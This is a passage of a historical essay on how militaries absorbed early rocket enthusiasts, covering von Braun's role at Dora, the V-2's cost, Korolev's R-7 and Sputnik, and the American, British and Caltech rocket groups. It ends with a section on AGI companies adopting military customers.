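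The professor was Charles Sadron, a member of the Resistance. Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who worked with von Braun in both countries, argued that von Braun was trying to rescue Sadron. He said von Braun could do nothing for the prisoners in general, but planned to set up the workshop and then have the group moved to Peenemünde, away from the camp.

Neufeld, who had discovered the letter, replied that it mentions only a workshop in the tunnels, and that von Braun must have known the SS would never release its prisoners into ordinary captivity. Stuhlinger was also recalling events nearly sixty years old and had a friend's reputation to protect. But Sadron's 1947 account supports part of the defence. He wrote that von Braun had been "almost generous" to him, had politely offered him a place in his laboratory, and had tried several times to help even after Sadron refused. Neufeld calls this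 the best evidence in von Braun's favour.

Both accounts of von Braun's motives could be partly true. He may well have felt sorry for Sadron, and he also wanted test equipment ready by 1 September. Some prisoners apparently did move to Dora as a result of what he arranged at Buchenwald, though Neufeld says nobody can prove it conclusively. If they did, Neufeld thinks the transfer could implicate von Braun in crimes against humanity, whatever his intentions were.

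In 1969 von Braun told a West German court that he had seen terrible conditions in the tunnels, but he never admitted to seeing bodies or receiving sabotage reports. He always denied any direct part in the abuse and said he would have been shot for objecting. Smithsonian magazine's *Wernher von Braun’s V-2 Rocket* notes that some survivors testified to his active involvement. Those accusations are disputed, but there is a case against him even without them, because his own letter shows that he chose prisoners for the factory.

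Von Braun's fear was reasonable, especially after his arrest. It explains why he did not protest, but not why he worked so hard. In Air & Space's *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know, and When Did He Know It?*, Neufeld accepts that von Braun could not have done much for the prisoners. Neufeld still holds him partly responsible, because he saw how they lived and kept working for the programme "day and night", with total commitment, even after the Gestapo released him.

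## Did the armies use the enthusiasts, or the enthusiasts the armies?

After the war, von Braun described his work for the German Army as a way of getting into space. If he was right, the enthusiasts used the armies at least as much as the armies used them. Historians have disagreed about this since the 1970s, partly because the dispute mixes three questions: who chose what the engineers built, whether working for the military brought spaceflight sooner, and whether the engineers' aim justified that work. A historian can believe that von Braun really wanted to go to the Moon and still think that the Army chose his rocket.

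### Bainbridge's "military detour"

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976) that a small social movement was largely responsible for the early development of space technology. Its members wanted to explore the planets, which no army, company or scientific body needed at the time.

*The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (Bainbridge, 2002) describes how such a movement grows. Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth at first worked on similar ideas independently. Their writings then spread through an informal international network of readers, some of whom founded the rocket societies. Finally, governments took over the movement's aims and turned them into space programmes. Von Braun and Korolev made that last step possible. Bainbridge calls them "shrewd and dynamic entrepreneurs" who took the movement on a "military detour" by winning the support of the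 German and Russian governments.

Part of his evidence is that the theorists and the societies came before the big rocket programmes. This evidence is stronger for Germany than for the Soviet Union, where the government was paying for rocket weapons before the first society existed.

Bainbridge also argues that ordinary motives cannot explain how far spaceflight went. Satellites for communications, weather and navigation are useful, but nobody needs to go beyond their orbits to make money. If science had been the main purpose, he writes, the United States could have kept building the Saturn I, a much smaller rocket than the one that went to the Moon. In a 1973 survey, soon after the last Moon landing, only 7.8 per cent of Americans wanted to spend more on space, and 61.4 per cent wanted to spend less. Bainbridge uses the survey to argue that spaceflight needs a new movement, but it also suggests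 there was never much ordinary demand for flights to the Moon.

*The strange contagion of a dream*, a popular essay in The Space Review, claims that von Braun diverted resources from the V-2 to spaceflight research and kept proposing a satellite to his SS commanders. The essay gives no evidence for the diversion, and the SS did not run the programme until the summer of 1944, after Dornberger had stopped even the paper studies of larger rockets.

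### Neufeld's reply

Neufeld has spent much of his career arguing that the German Army had its own reasons for building the A-4. In his account, Becker was mainly responsible in the early years. Becker believed that the surprise use of a radically new weapon could break an enemy's morale. He explained away the failure of the Paris Gun, probably by arguing that it had not been new enough.

Neufeld's chapter in *Remembering the Space Age* (2008) criticizes Bainbridge's book for containing "not one scrap of archival research". The chapter also notes that most of the 120 or so specialists who followed von Braun to the United States had joined him during the Third Reich and had no earlier connection with rockets or spaceflight. A few spaceflight believers led the group, but writers have tended to treat von Braun's life story as typical of all its members.

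Neufeld and Bainbridge agree on more than this suggests. Neufeld also traces the German ballistic missile to the spaceflight fad of the 1920s. Bainbridge replies that his critics concentrate on later years, and accepts that historians can debate how long the movement stayed influential. So they mainly disagree about who was in charge once the Army was paying for the work.

The evidence from those years favours Neufeld. Dornberger had based the A-4's range and payload on those of a gun. In November 1938, nearly four years before an A-4 flew, the Army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, ordered a missile factory at Peenemünde. When war broke out, he gave the project urgent priority but wanted the missile ready by September 1941 instead of 1943. People who wanted to reach space needed test stands and time, and had little use for a factory for mass-producing missiles or a deadline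 the engineers could not meet.

Even so, Neufeld agreed in a 2007 interview with HistoryNet that Peenemünde could hardly have existed without von Braun, because very few engineers can manage thousands of people. Von Braun had a great deal of influence over whether the missile worked, but much less say in its purpose.

### How far to trust the memoirs

The idea of a detour comes partly from von Braun's own accounts, which changed with the audience. In a 1950 manuscript of his memoir, he wrote of the Army's first approaches that "we felt no moral scruples about the possible future use of our brainchild", and in the same passage he compared the Army to a golden cow. The passage appeared in a *New Yorker* profile in 1951, but not in the version of the memoir he published in 1956.

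Ghostwriters wrote his next two memoirs. The first, *Why I Chose America* (1952), came out during the anti-communist scare and presented him as a patriotic convert to American life and Christianity. The second followed in 1958, after he helped launch the first American satellite. He left his SS membership out of all of them. He told the US Army that he had joined the Nazi Party in 1939, two years later than he had, and he let his first English-language biographer print 1942.

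Dornberger's book was less concerned with space, although its German subtitle means "The Shot into Space". Franz Ludwig Neher, a popular aviation writer and former Nazi propagandist, rewrote it for publication in 1952. The book blames Hitler's doubts for delaying the missile by two years and says Hitler became an enthusiast only in July 1943. Dornberger left out a meeting in August 1941 at which, according to his note from the time, Hitler called the missile revolutionary for warfare throughout the world.

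The golden cow passage seems to support Bainbridge, and it is more believable because von Braun had some reason to suppress it. But he also had a reason to welcome it. He had built missiles for Hitler and now lived in Texas, and the passage flattered him by describing the group as interested only in exploring space.

The evidence that von Braun himself wanted spaceflight is better. The Gestapo arrested him partly because he had reportedly talked about spaceships, at a time when such talk could only hurt him. Neufeld became convinced that the obsession was real when he found that von Braun had wanted to land on the Moon himself. Willy Ley, who met von Braun again in December 1946, wrote privately that von Braun "simply wanted to build rockets" and seemed neither a strong opponent of the Nazis nor much of a Nazi.

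Von Braun's later regrets are harder to accept. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, describes him as long sceptical of the V-2's military value and ambivalent about building it. It relies partly on the *New Yorker* profile, in which he spoke of "genuine regret" that the missile had been used to kill. But a captured German officer told the British that von Braun had admitted only very late in the war that the V-2 would not perform as Hitler had been promised. Neufeld concludes that von Braun believed in the weapon until then. Von Braun could easily have wanted both a spaceship and a successful missile.

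### Siddiqi on weapons work and public advocacy

In *The Red Rockets' Glare*, a history of Soviet spaceflight up to 1957, Siddiqi argues that a few key people did secret rocket work for the military while talking publicly about space, and that each activity helped the other. He doesn't choose between saying that the armies used the enthusiasts and saying that the enthusiasts used the armies. Korolev, who was sincere in both roles, provided an early example in 1934, when he published a book on high-altitude flight while working on winged missiles.

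*Sputnik in Russian Cultural History*, Pollock's review of Siddiqi's book, says that Siddiqi traces Sputnik to informal networks of enthusiasts that formed before 1917 and treats the Cold War as little more than the setting. This explains well why people like Korolev had satellite plans ready, but it explains less well who paid for the rocket, because public enthusiasm in the 1920s had not even produced a laboratory for Tsander.

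### The V-2's cost and military effect

The V-2 was such poor value that it can look as if someone other than the Army must have wanted it. Germany fired about 3,200, each carrying roughly a tonne of explosive. Neufeld says an American B-17 bomber could carry perhaps six times as much. At that capacity, about 530 bomber flights could have delivered the same total. With only a third of that load per flight, B-17s would have needed about 1,600 flights, and most of the aircraft would have come back to fly again. Neufeld puts the missile's probable error at about ten miles (16 km), more than twenty times the 750 metres Dornberger had asked for.

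The blogger ckalitin (2026) quotes a defence, apparently Dornberger's, that an A-4 cost only 38,000 marks and was cheap compared with a lost bomber. But prisoners built the missiles, and that figure excludes development. The Army spent 300 million marks at Peenemünde, which adds about 94,000 marks for each missile fired.

Neufeld, in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* (2020), estimates that a V-2 cost at least ten times as much as a V-1, the air force's flying bomb. The V-1 was also inaccurate, but the Allies could shoot it down, so they diverted far more guns and aircraft to stopping it. They put less effort into stopping the V-2 because nothing could stop it in flight.

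An essay on Weapons and Warfare cites the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate that V-weapons production in 1944–45 cost as much as 24,000 fighters, when Germany was building 36,000 aircraft a year. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who analysed bomber losses for the Royal Air Force during the war, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2008 that each V-2 cost at least as much as a fighter. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because at one fighter per V-2 and a tenth of a fighter per V-1, all the missiles fired would have cost as much as about 5,400 fighters. Either Dyson's minimum is much too low, or the survey included a lot besides the missiles fired. Even 5,400 extra fighters would have mattered, although Germany would also have needed pilots and fuel for them.

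Dyson thinks von Braun pushed for a rocket that could fly into space without caring whether the Army had a sensible use for it. One exchange at the August 1941 meeting supports this view. Hitler asked whether a missile arriving faster than sound would bury itself before it exploded, and von Braun admitted he had not thought about this. Hitler added that the missile was only a longer-range artillery shell and that the Army would therefore need hundreds of thousands.

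But armies can choose bad weapons on their own, so the V-2's failure does not show that von Braun was responsible for the German Army's poor choice. Dyson himself says that the Army wanted an advanced project to rival the air force's. Becker had his theory of surprise, and nobody in 1936 could be sure how poor the guidance would turn out to be. Neufeld also suspects that the Army once considered filling the missile with poison gas, which would have made its inaccuracy matter less, though no documents survive to prove it.

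### Von Braun's team in the United States

The US Army brought von Braun's team to America for their knowledge of missiles, under Project Paperclip, a programme to recruit German and Austrian specialists. Neufeld puts the number of recruits at 1,000 or more by the 1960s, about a fifth of them in von Braun's group, while Library of Social Science gives about 1,500 by 1962.

The best early description of the group comes from Walter Jessel, a Jewish refugee from Frankfurt and US Army intelligence officer who screened them in Bavaria in June 1945, before any of them had published a memoir. The group he described does not sound much like a spaceflight movement. It included some early rocket developers and some soldiers whom the Army had posted to Peenemünde, but most were technicians from industry and engineering schools. Jessel thought they wanted above all to continue their work. Of Dornberger's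 circle he wrote, "They are mercenaries who want to sell their weapon."

For several years the team rebuilt captured V-2s in Texas because the Army had no money for new rockets. Some of these V-2s carried scientific instruments. Von Braun decided that Congress would pay for space travel only if voters cared about it, so in 1952 he began promoting it in *Collier's*, a magazine with millions of readers.

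He described a space station as a weapon when he spoke to audiences worried about defence. In 1952 he told a group of business leaders that rocketry could bring "a permanent peace", and in another speech that year he asked for four billion dollars over ten years to achieve "space superiority". The station in his novel about Mars could destroy Soviet targets with nuclear missiles. He was openly trying to use military fears to get money for spaceflight, and the evidence does not depend on his memoirs.

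The government never built the station, and the Army had his team develop the Redstone missile. He got his chance to launch a satellite only after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and the US Navy's rocket had crashed on its launch pad. His team put Explorer 1 into orbit in early 1958.

In July of that year the government created a civilian space agency, NASA, which took over von Braun's group in 1960 and put it to work on the Saturn rockets, designed for spaceflight rather than as weapons. After President Kennedy decided to send people to the Moon, the largest Saturn carried the astronauts there. Bainbridge's account fits this period best, since no army needed a Moon landing. But American leaders were paying to beat the Soviet Union, and von Braun had not created that rivalry. Robert MacGregor, also writing in *Remembering the Space Age*, argues that officials modelled NASA largely on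 the civilian agency that ran atomic energy.

### From the R-7 to Sputnik

Korolev came closest to doing what Bainbridge describes. By the mid-1950s he was chief designer of the R-7, a missile meant to carry a nuclear warhead of about five tonnes over 8,000 km. A missile with that range must reach at least 6,800 m/s, or about 87 per cent of orbital speed, whereas the A-4 had reached 21 per cent.

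Replacing the heavy warhead with a small satellite could make up the difference. Suppose that, after dropping its boosters, the R-7's central section weighed 7.5 tonnes empty and still had 50 tonnes of propellant, with an exhaust speed of 3,000 m/s. With a five-tonne warhead it would gain

3,000 × ln(62.5 ÷ 12.5) ≈ 4,830 m/s

Without the warhead it would gain

3,000 × ln(57.5 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 6,110 m/s

The extra 1,280 m/s is more than the missing 1,000 m/s, although a real launch would lose some of it to gravity. A Soviet intercontinental missile that could carry such a heavy bomb was nearly a satellite launcher.

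In May 1954, the month the government approved the R-7, Korolev sent officials a satellite proposal written by Tikhonravov, his old colleague from GIRD. The government agreed in January 1956. The planned satellite fell behind schedule, so Korolev substituted a simple one weighing 84 kg and launched it on 4 October 1957, six weeks after the R-7's first successful flight.

The Soviet state had chosen the rocket to threaten the United States with nuclear weapons. Two former amateurs had proposed the satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet leaders do not seem to have expected much from it, since *Pravda* printed a short technical announcement below an article about preparing for winter. The newspaper began to call Sputnik a great victory over capitalism almost a week later, after its editors had seen the American reaction.

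The bomb's designers probably helped Korolev more than any spaceflight enthusiast did. Harrison explains that the Soviet Union built very powerful rockets to carry its bulky warheads, while the Americans spent longer shrinking their warheads and then built smaller rockets. As a result, the Americans struggled to lift heavy loads into space.

### Whether spaceflight came sooner

In the National WWII Museum interview, Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward intercontinental missiles and space launchers by as much as a decade. Soviet engineers certainly gained from it. Korolev was on the team that investigated Peenemünde in 1945, although the Germans had removed much of the equipment. Another article on Weapons and Warfare describes how American trucks had already taken 14 tons of documents from a mine. By 1948 Korolev's engineers had built an improved V-2, and by 1949 they had a missile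 with a longer range.

The V-2 probably sped up the development of long-range missiles by a decade at most. After 1945, both superpowers would have wanted long-range missiles for their atomic bombs even if no one had built a V-2, and both had their own rocket engineers. Neufeld says much of American rocket development came from the US Air Force's spending on intercontinental missiles, and that von Braun's group made its most important contribution later, with the Saturn.

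The enthusiasts probably had little effect on the date of the first satellite. American and Soviet scientists already hoped to launch one in 1957 or 1958 as part of an international study of the Earth, so without Korolev the first satellite might have been American and a few months later. The enthusiasts may have had more effect on what people thought was possible. The National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier* reports Winter's view that the early societies' greatest contribution was to create a generation ready to accept spaceflight. If so, they also helped make a Moon landing a goal that a president could propose. That is plausible, but nobody can say how long a landing would have taken without them.

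### Whether the aim justified the work

Dyson admires von Braun for pursuing his vision even when that meant a pact with the devil, and thinks von Braun got more out of the Nazi leaders than they got out of him. That seems wrong about the war years, when von Braun's work gave Hitler a missile but did not produce a rocket that could reach orbit. The Moon landing came 24 years after the war, under another government.

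Dyson also argues that lasting peace requires an amnesty for all but the worst war criminals. He admits a personal interest, because he worked with the people who planned the bombing of Dresden, which killed many thousands of civilians. But his argument is about how the winners should treat people after a war, so someone could agree that the United States was right to employ von Braun and still think von Braun was wrong to keep working on the V-2.

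The work is also difficult to defend by its results. If the V-2 brought spaceflight forward by ten years at most, von Braun's defenders can weigh only those ten years, not spaceflight itself, against the deaths of at least 10,000 prisoners. The defence does not cover the many engineers at Peenemünde who had no particular interest in space. Dyson also points out that von Braun, a trained pilot, could have left rocketry and joined the air force instead of accepting SS rank.

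Korolev built missiles meant for nuclear war, but he is easier to excuse because he had much less freedom to refuse. When he began working on long-range missiles in 1945, he had been out of custody for only about a year.

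## The conditions for absorption, tested on the American and British societies

The army took over the leading rocket groups in both Germany and the Soviet Union. The two cases had much else in common, so nobody can tell from them alone which shared conditions mattered. American and British enthusiasts had similar aims and were just as short of money, but their groups fared differently.

The German and Soviet histories suggest seven conditions that might lead an army to absorb a rocket group:

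- Rockets cost more than members and private donors could pay.
- There was no other large customer.
- A weapon and a spacecraft needed the same hardware.
- The armed forces had officers who could judge the work.
- An army could hire the engineers away one at a time.
- The state could close down outside work.
- The engineers saw military work as a stage towards their own goal.

### The American Rocket Society and the Navy

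Eleven men and one woman founded the American Interplanetary Society in a New York apartment on 4 April 1930. Nine of the twelve wrote science fiction or worked for the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback. G. Edward Pendray, a newspaper reporter who became the society's second president, told Winter that the founders had expected a few public meetings and some newspaper announcements to bring in all the support they needed. In January 1931, when the society had about 100 members, about 2,000 people came to a museum to hear a talk and see the technical scenes from *Frau im Mond*.

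That spring Pendray and his wife visited the Raketenflugplatz and watched a motor firing, and the Americans then began building their own rockets. The first, based on the VfR's Repulsor, used a cocktail shaker as its water jacket and cost $49.40 because companies donated the liquid oxygen and the aluminium castings. It never flew, but the second rose 76 metres in May 1933 and the fourth reached 116 metres in September 1934. The society had $15.37 in the bank that year. It also changed its name to the American Rocket Society, because members thought the word "interplanetary" was putting people off.

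In February 1934 Pendray drew up a plan to raise $100,000 from the Smithsonian Institution, the Weather Bureau and others for five years of work on high-altitude rockets for weather research. That was $20,000 a year, two-fifths of what the German Army had given its programme in 1930. A sympathetic professor of aeronautics told him the plan was too vague, and nothing came of it. A second attempt in 1938 also failed. Some private money for rockets did exist. A Guggenheim family foundation gave Robert Goddard considerable support after the aviator Charles Lindbergh intervened, but Goddard had avoided the society for years.

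The society gave up flying liquid-fuel rockets and tested motors on the ground instead. James Wyld, a young member who had studied at Princeton, built the best motor, which used its own fuel for cooling. On 10 December 1938 it ran for about 13.5 seconds, gave 41 kg of thrust and was almost cool to the touch afterwards. Winter gives its best exhaust speed as 2,094 m/s, slightly higher than the A-4's. A few amateurs had matched a national weapons programme in exhaust speed, although the A-4's motor gave about 600 times as much thrust.

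Nobody bought the motor, and Wyld took a job with the government's aeronautical research agency. The motor did not run again until June 1941. According to Air & Space's *Jimmy Wyld, the Young Genius Who Jump-Started the U.S. Rocket Business* (2016), it produced 61 kg of thrust for 45 seconds in the last test that summer.

Another member, Lovell Lawrence, was then working in Washington. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says he found some interest at the Navy but learned that he needed a company to do business with it. On 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Lawrence, Wyld and two other members founded Reaction Motors. The Navy became its main customer and first wanted rockets to help heavily loaded seaplanes take off. Later the company built the motor for the X-1, the first aircraft to fly faster than sound. According to Invention & Technology's *Reaction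 Motors, Inc*, it also built motors for a Navy missile and NASA's unmanned Moon landers. Reaction Motors became part of the Thiokol chemical company in 1958.

So the Navy got the society's best motor and the people who understood it. But the four men owned the company that sold the motor, and the society continued without them, with more than 20,000 members when it merged with another engineering body in 1963.

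### The Caltech group and the Army Air Corps

The group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) is an awkward comparison because it was never a rocket society. Winter leaves it out of his history on the grounds that its members had no interest in winning over the public. But it began as an unpaid civilian project, and the military later paid for all of it.

Frank Malina, a graduate student, wanted to build a rocket that would carry instruments higher than balloons could. John Parsons, a self-taught chemist, and Edward Forman, a mechanic, came to Caltech looking for help with a liquid-fuel motor. Theodore von Kármán, who ran the aeronautics laboratory, let all three work there, although Parsons and Forman were neither students nor staff. He had no money for them, and Malina recalled in *The Rocket Pioneers* (1986) that nobody paid them for three years.

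They first fired a motor on 31 October 1936 in a dry riverbed near Pasadena. In the last test that day, the oxygen hose caught fire and swung around on the ground, and everyone ran. By January 1937 they had a motor that ran for 44 seconds. That spring Weld Arnold, an assistant in the astrophysics laboratory, offered them $1,000 to let him join as their photographer, and he brought the first $100 in small notes wrapped in newspaper.

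Outside interest came in the second half of 1938. In August the president of Consolidated Aircraft asked Caltech whether rockets could help large flying boats take off. In October a senior officer from Army Ordnance told the group that, judging by the Army's experience, rockets had little military use. But Engineering and Science, Caltech's magazine, reports that two months later General H. H. Arnold, the head of the Army Air Corps, asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences to study several problems, including rockets for boosting aeroplanes.

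The Academy gave Caltech $1,000 to prepare a research plan. "Rocket" still had such a bad name among scientists that Malina and von Kármán wrote "jet" instead. They asked for $100,000 for the year beginning in July 1939 and got $10,000. A year later the Air Corps took over as direct sponsor. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the project became in 1944, the group used solid-fuel rockets in August 1941 to get a small aeroplane off the ground in half the normal distance. By about 1946 Caltech counted more than 385 staff at the laboratory and valued the site and its equipment at about $3 million.

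The Army therefore paid for the whole group without breaking it up. Caltech continued to run the laboratory, and Malina was its acting director until 1946.

### The British Interplanetary Society and the Explosives Act

Phillip Cleator, a 23-year-old engineer, founded the British Interplanetary Society in Liverpool in October 1933 after reading about the American society in one of Gernsback's magazines. An Air Ministry official wrote that jet propulsion showed no sign of competing with the propeller, so the government would not spend time or money on it.

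Popular accounts usually blame the law for the society's lack of rockets. The *Explosives Act 1875* listed rockets among explosives, next to fireworks and fog signals. Parliament can only have been thinking of powder rockets, but on a plain reading the word also covers liquid-fuel ones. The Act also covered any substance made or used to produce "a practical effect by explosion or a pyrotechnic effect". It allowed gunpowder to be made only in a licensed factory, apart from small amounts for chemical experiments that had no practical use. In 1936 Ralph Morris, a member in London, designed a liquid-fuel rocket, and the government then told him to stop. Cleator complained to at least two members of Parliament, and an official reply confirmed that such experiments would break the Act, without explaining how.

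A court considered the question in 1937, after a teenage group, the Manchester Interplanetary Society, tried to launch six powder rockets in front of a crowd on 27 March. Five barely left the ground, and the sixth burst and injured some spectators. The authorities summoned four members, and in June the magistrate suggested dropping the case if the group's president, Eric Burgess, promised not to use potassium chlorate and sulphur again.

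Winter thinks this ended any chance of further experiments by either society. Burgess gave a milder account the next year in the bulletin of the British Interplanetary Society (1938). He wrote that the magistrate said the law was there to protect people, not to prevent experiments, and never decided whether an interplanetary rocket was a firework. Gatland's *Rocket Propulsion* (1945) also attributes the offence to the potassium chlorate. Burgess is probably right about what the court decided, but he kept experimenting in secret, once under cover of fog, so he must still have felt at risk.

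Enforcement was also patchy. In June 1934 Gerhard Zucker, a German who promoted rocket mail, fired two rockets in Sussex carrying 2,864 pieces of mail. Journalists watched the launches, but nobody prosecuted him.

Lack of money was at least as serious an obstacle. The society's research fund stood at £5, and two fuel tests used up half of it. Robert Truax, an American midshipman who built his own rocket motors, visited in July 1938. He recalled that the members had neither the money nor the facilities to experiment. Instead, they designed a Moon ship on paper. It had 2,490 separate solid-fuel rockets, and they estimated that a return trip would cost £200,000. Air & Space's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* quotes one officer who hoped the design would show that the society could be "entrusted with a scientific task".

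*The Rocket in Britain 1900-1939* (Becklake and Perera, 2018) describes the country's rocket work in this period as minor, but the government did fund some of it. Alwyn Crow worked on rockets for the Ministry of Supply, and the inventor Harry Grindell-Matthews reportedly received £25,000 to develop an aerial torpedo against enemy aircraft. But the state did not want the amateurs' work. Burgess finished designing a liquid-fuel rocket in 1940 and proposed it as an anti-aircraft weapon, without success. A Navy research official had already told him there was no interest in liquid propellants. The British Interplanetary Society closed when war began in 1939 and started again afterwards.

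### Five groups and seven conditions

Scoring the five groups takes some judgement. Long-range missiles and spacecraft needed similar motors in every country, so the table's third row records whether the armed forces wanted that kind of hardware.

| Condition | VfR | GIRD | American Rocket Society | British Interplanetary Society | Caltech group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs beyond private means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
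| No other large customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; one aircraft maker asked for advice |
| Shared hardware | Yes, for a long-range missile | Partly, for missiles and rocket planes | Partly, for take-off motors | Not wanted | Partly, for take-off motors, then missiles |
| Officers able to judge | Yes | Partly; the Army had its own rocket laboratory | Probably, by 1941 | No sign of it for liquid fuel | Partly; the Air Corps asked scientists |
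| Engineers hired singly | Yes | Possible, but the Army took the group | Possible, but the Navy bought from a company | Possible, but nobody tried | Possible, but the Army paid the group |
| State able to close outside work | Yes | Yes, but little used | No | Partly, through a safety law | No |
| Military work as a stage | Von Braun yes; others divided | Korolev yes | Unclear | Some offered help | Partly |
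| **Result** | Army hired members; society collapsed | Merged with an Army laboratory | Four members sold motors to the Navy; society survived | No absorption | Military paid for the whole group |

### Which conditions look necessary

All five groups were too poor to build large rockets, and none had a big civilian customer. These two conditions may well be necessary, because a group with plenty of civilian money could have turned an army down. But they were not enough. The British society met both, and so did the Cleveland Rocket Society, which the German-born engineer Ernst Loebell founded in Ohio in 1933. Loebell paid for its last motors by selling souvenir envelopes for a rocket flight that never took place. He asked industry and the military for help, but neither gave him any. The society had stopped work by the summer of 1937.

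The British and Cleveland groups lacked an armed service that wanted their motors. The American Rocket Society shows this best because its circumstances can be compared at different dates. In December 1938 it was poor and had a good motor that nobody bought. Three years later it was still poor, but the Navy wanted a better version of the same motor. The war contributed to this change, though the improvement to the motor must have helped too.

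The shared hardware condition therefore looks necessary, but in a looser form. The military has to want something the group can make, though it need not be a weapon. Rockets that help seaplanes take off are not much like ballistic missiles, but military demand for them gave Wyld and his partners a reason to build better liquid-fuel motors, which later went into research rockets and spacecraft.

Expert officers like Becker and Dornberger helped the German Army choose its engineers well, but they were probably not essential. A service needs advice it trusts, and that advice can come from people other than its officers. The Air Corps, for example, asked the National Academy of Sciences. The Army Ordnance officer who visited Caltech in 1938 could draw on his service's experience, but it led him to the wrong conclusion.

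Hiring engineers one at a time made absorption harsher for the society they left. It let the German Army hire von Braun without dealing with Nebel, but the Soviet and American forces got what they wanted from whole groups or a company. Losing one engineer could easily hurt a small society, even when nobody intended harm. When Wyld took his government job, the American society's most important motor sat idle for two and a half years.

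The power to shut down outside rocket work seems neither necessary nor sufficient for absorption. The Air Corps took on the Caltech group without it, and Britain had some of this power but absorbed nobody. In Germany, the Army hired von Braun before the Nazis came to power and before the bans on outside work. The bans mattered because they left engineers such as Klaus Riedel no other employer for large rockets, whereas Lawrence and his partners could own their company and choose their customers.

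An army needs some willing engineers, and it seems to have had little trouble finding them. Their reasons mattered less than their willingness. Korolev and von Braun could see a missile as a step towards a spaceship. Malina had wanted a research rocket and turned to military work because he expected a war in Europe. His laboratory launched a high-altitude research rocket, the WAC Corporal, in 1945, but he was unhappy about planning missiles for atomic bombs and left to work for UNESCO in Paris. Parsons and Forman were delighted to be paid at last. Cleator had also tried to interest the British authorities, though in September 1939 he told Pendray that he hated to think of the rocket "turned to destructive purposes".

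### What five cases cannot prove

Some of these conclusions depend on which groups count. If the Caltech group is excluded because it was never a society, the only full absorptions are the German and Soviet ones. Both states could shut down outside work, and that power would appear necessary for absorption. The main evidence against this would be Reaction Motors, a partial absorption that left the society intact.

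Luck is also a problem. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with absorption, and half of all rocket groups happen to meet it. The chance that the VfR, GIRD and the Caltech group all meet it is one in eight. With seven such conditions, assuming they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them looks necessary by luck is

1 − (7/8)⁷ ≈ 0.61

A condition that nine groups in ten meet would pass the same test 73 per cent of the time. The poverty shared by all five groups therefore proves little, and without a rich society to compare them with, nobody can check whether one would have escaped absorption.

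The conditions may also work only in combination. Expert officers, for example, might matter a great deal in a country with no academy of sciences to consult, but hardly at all in one with several. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and five groups can cover at most five of those combinations.

The groups also copied each other, so they are not five independent tests. The Americans built their first rocket after visiting Berlin, and Cleator got the idea for his society from the Americans. The Caltech group modelled its first motor on one that the American Rocket Society had tried. Parsons and Forman came to Caltech after reading newspaper reports of a lecture based on the work of Eugen Sänger, the Austrian engineer whom the German government later hired. The armies influenced one another too. In 1938 Army Ordnance's officer had seen no use for rockets. Intelligence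 reports about German long-range missiles later prompted the Caltech laboratory to propose developing its own, and in 1944 Ordnance paid it to do so.

The timing also makes the American cases harder to interpret. The Air Corps began paying as Europe went to war, and Reaction Motors was founded just after the United States joined in, whereas the German Army had started its programme in peacetime. The American cases can show that a democracy could absorb rocket engineers without closing their society, but not that it would have done so without a war.

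## How the AGI community became companies with military customers

In the early 2000s, AI researchers took people who wanted to build AGI about as seriously as astronomers had taken the rocket societies. Most researchers worked on narrow problems such as speech recognition, and many thought that talk of human-level machines embarrassed the field. Twenty years later, companies that had grown out of this small community were selling AI to the US armed forces, and in 2026 one of them sued the Defense Department.

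### From enthusiasts to companies

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on the military dangers of nanotechnology and other new technologies. It caught on only after Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a collection of papers published in 2007. The first AGI conference was held in Memphis the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AGI, but soon came to think it could be extremely dangerous. The institute's summits introduced researchers to wealthy people, including the investor Peter Thiel.

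Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with Thiel among the first investors. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had made Google promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they wanted AI to benefit humanity and did not want to depend on profit. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but by OpenAI's later account only about $135 million arrived. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would harm humanity or concentrate too much power in a few hands, though it did not rule out military customers. Training large models took far more computing power than donors would pay for. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money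 but capped their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

Several researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. They made it a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic's purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It took private investment from the start.

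By the time the armed forces became important customers, all three groups had secured far more private funding than any rocket society ever had.

### Project Maven and Google's principles

The first large protest came from Google's staff. In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. Google said the work was not for offensive purposes. When employees learned of the contract in early 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned.

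In June 2018 Google responded to the protest by deciding not to renew its Project Maven contract and publishing a set of AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in other areas. Project Maven continued with other suppliers.

### How the companies loosened their rules

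OpenAI's terms of use banned "military and warfare" applications until 10 January 2024, when the company removed those words. It still banned using its products to develop weapons or harm people. A spokesperson said that some national security work, such as a project with a Pentagon research agency on securing software, fitted OpenAI's mission. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defending against drones.

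Anthropic loosened its rules through its contracts. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use its model, Claude, to analyse foreign intelligence. That November it began supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. By January 2026 its terms for the military also allowed offensive cyber operations.

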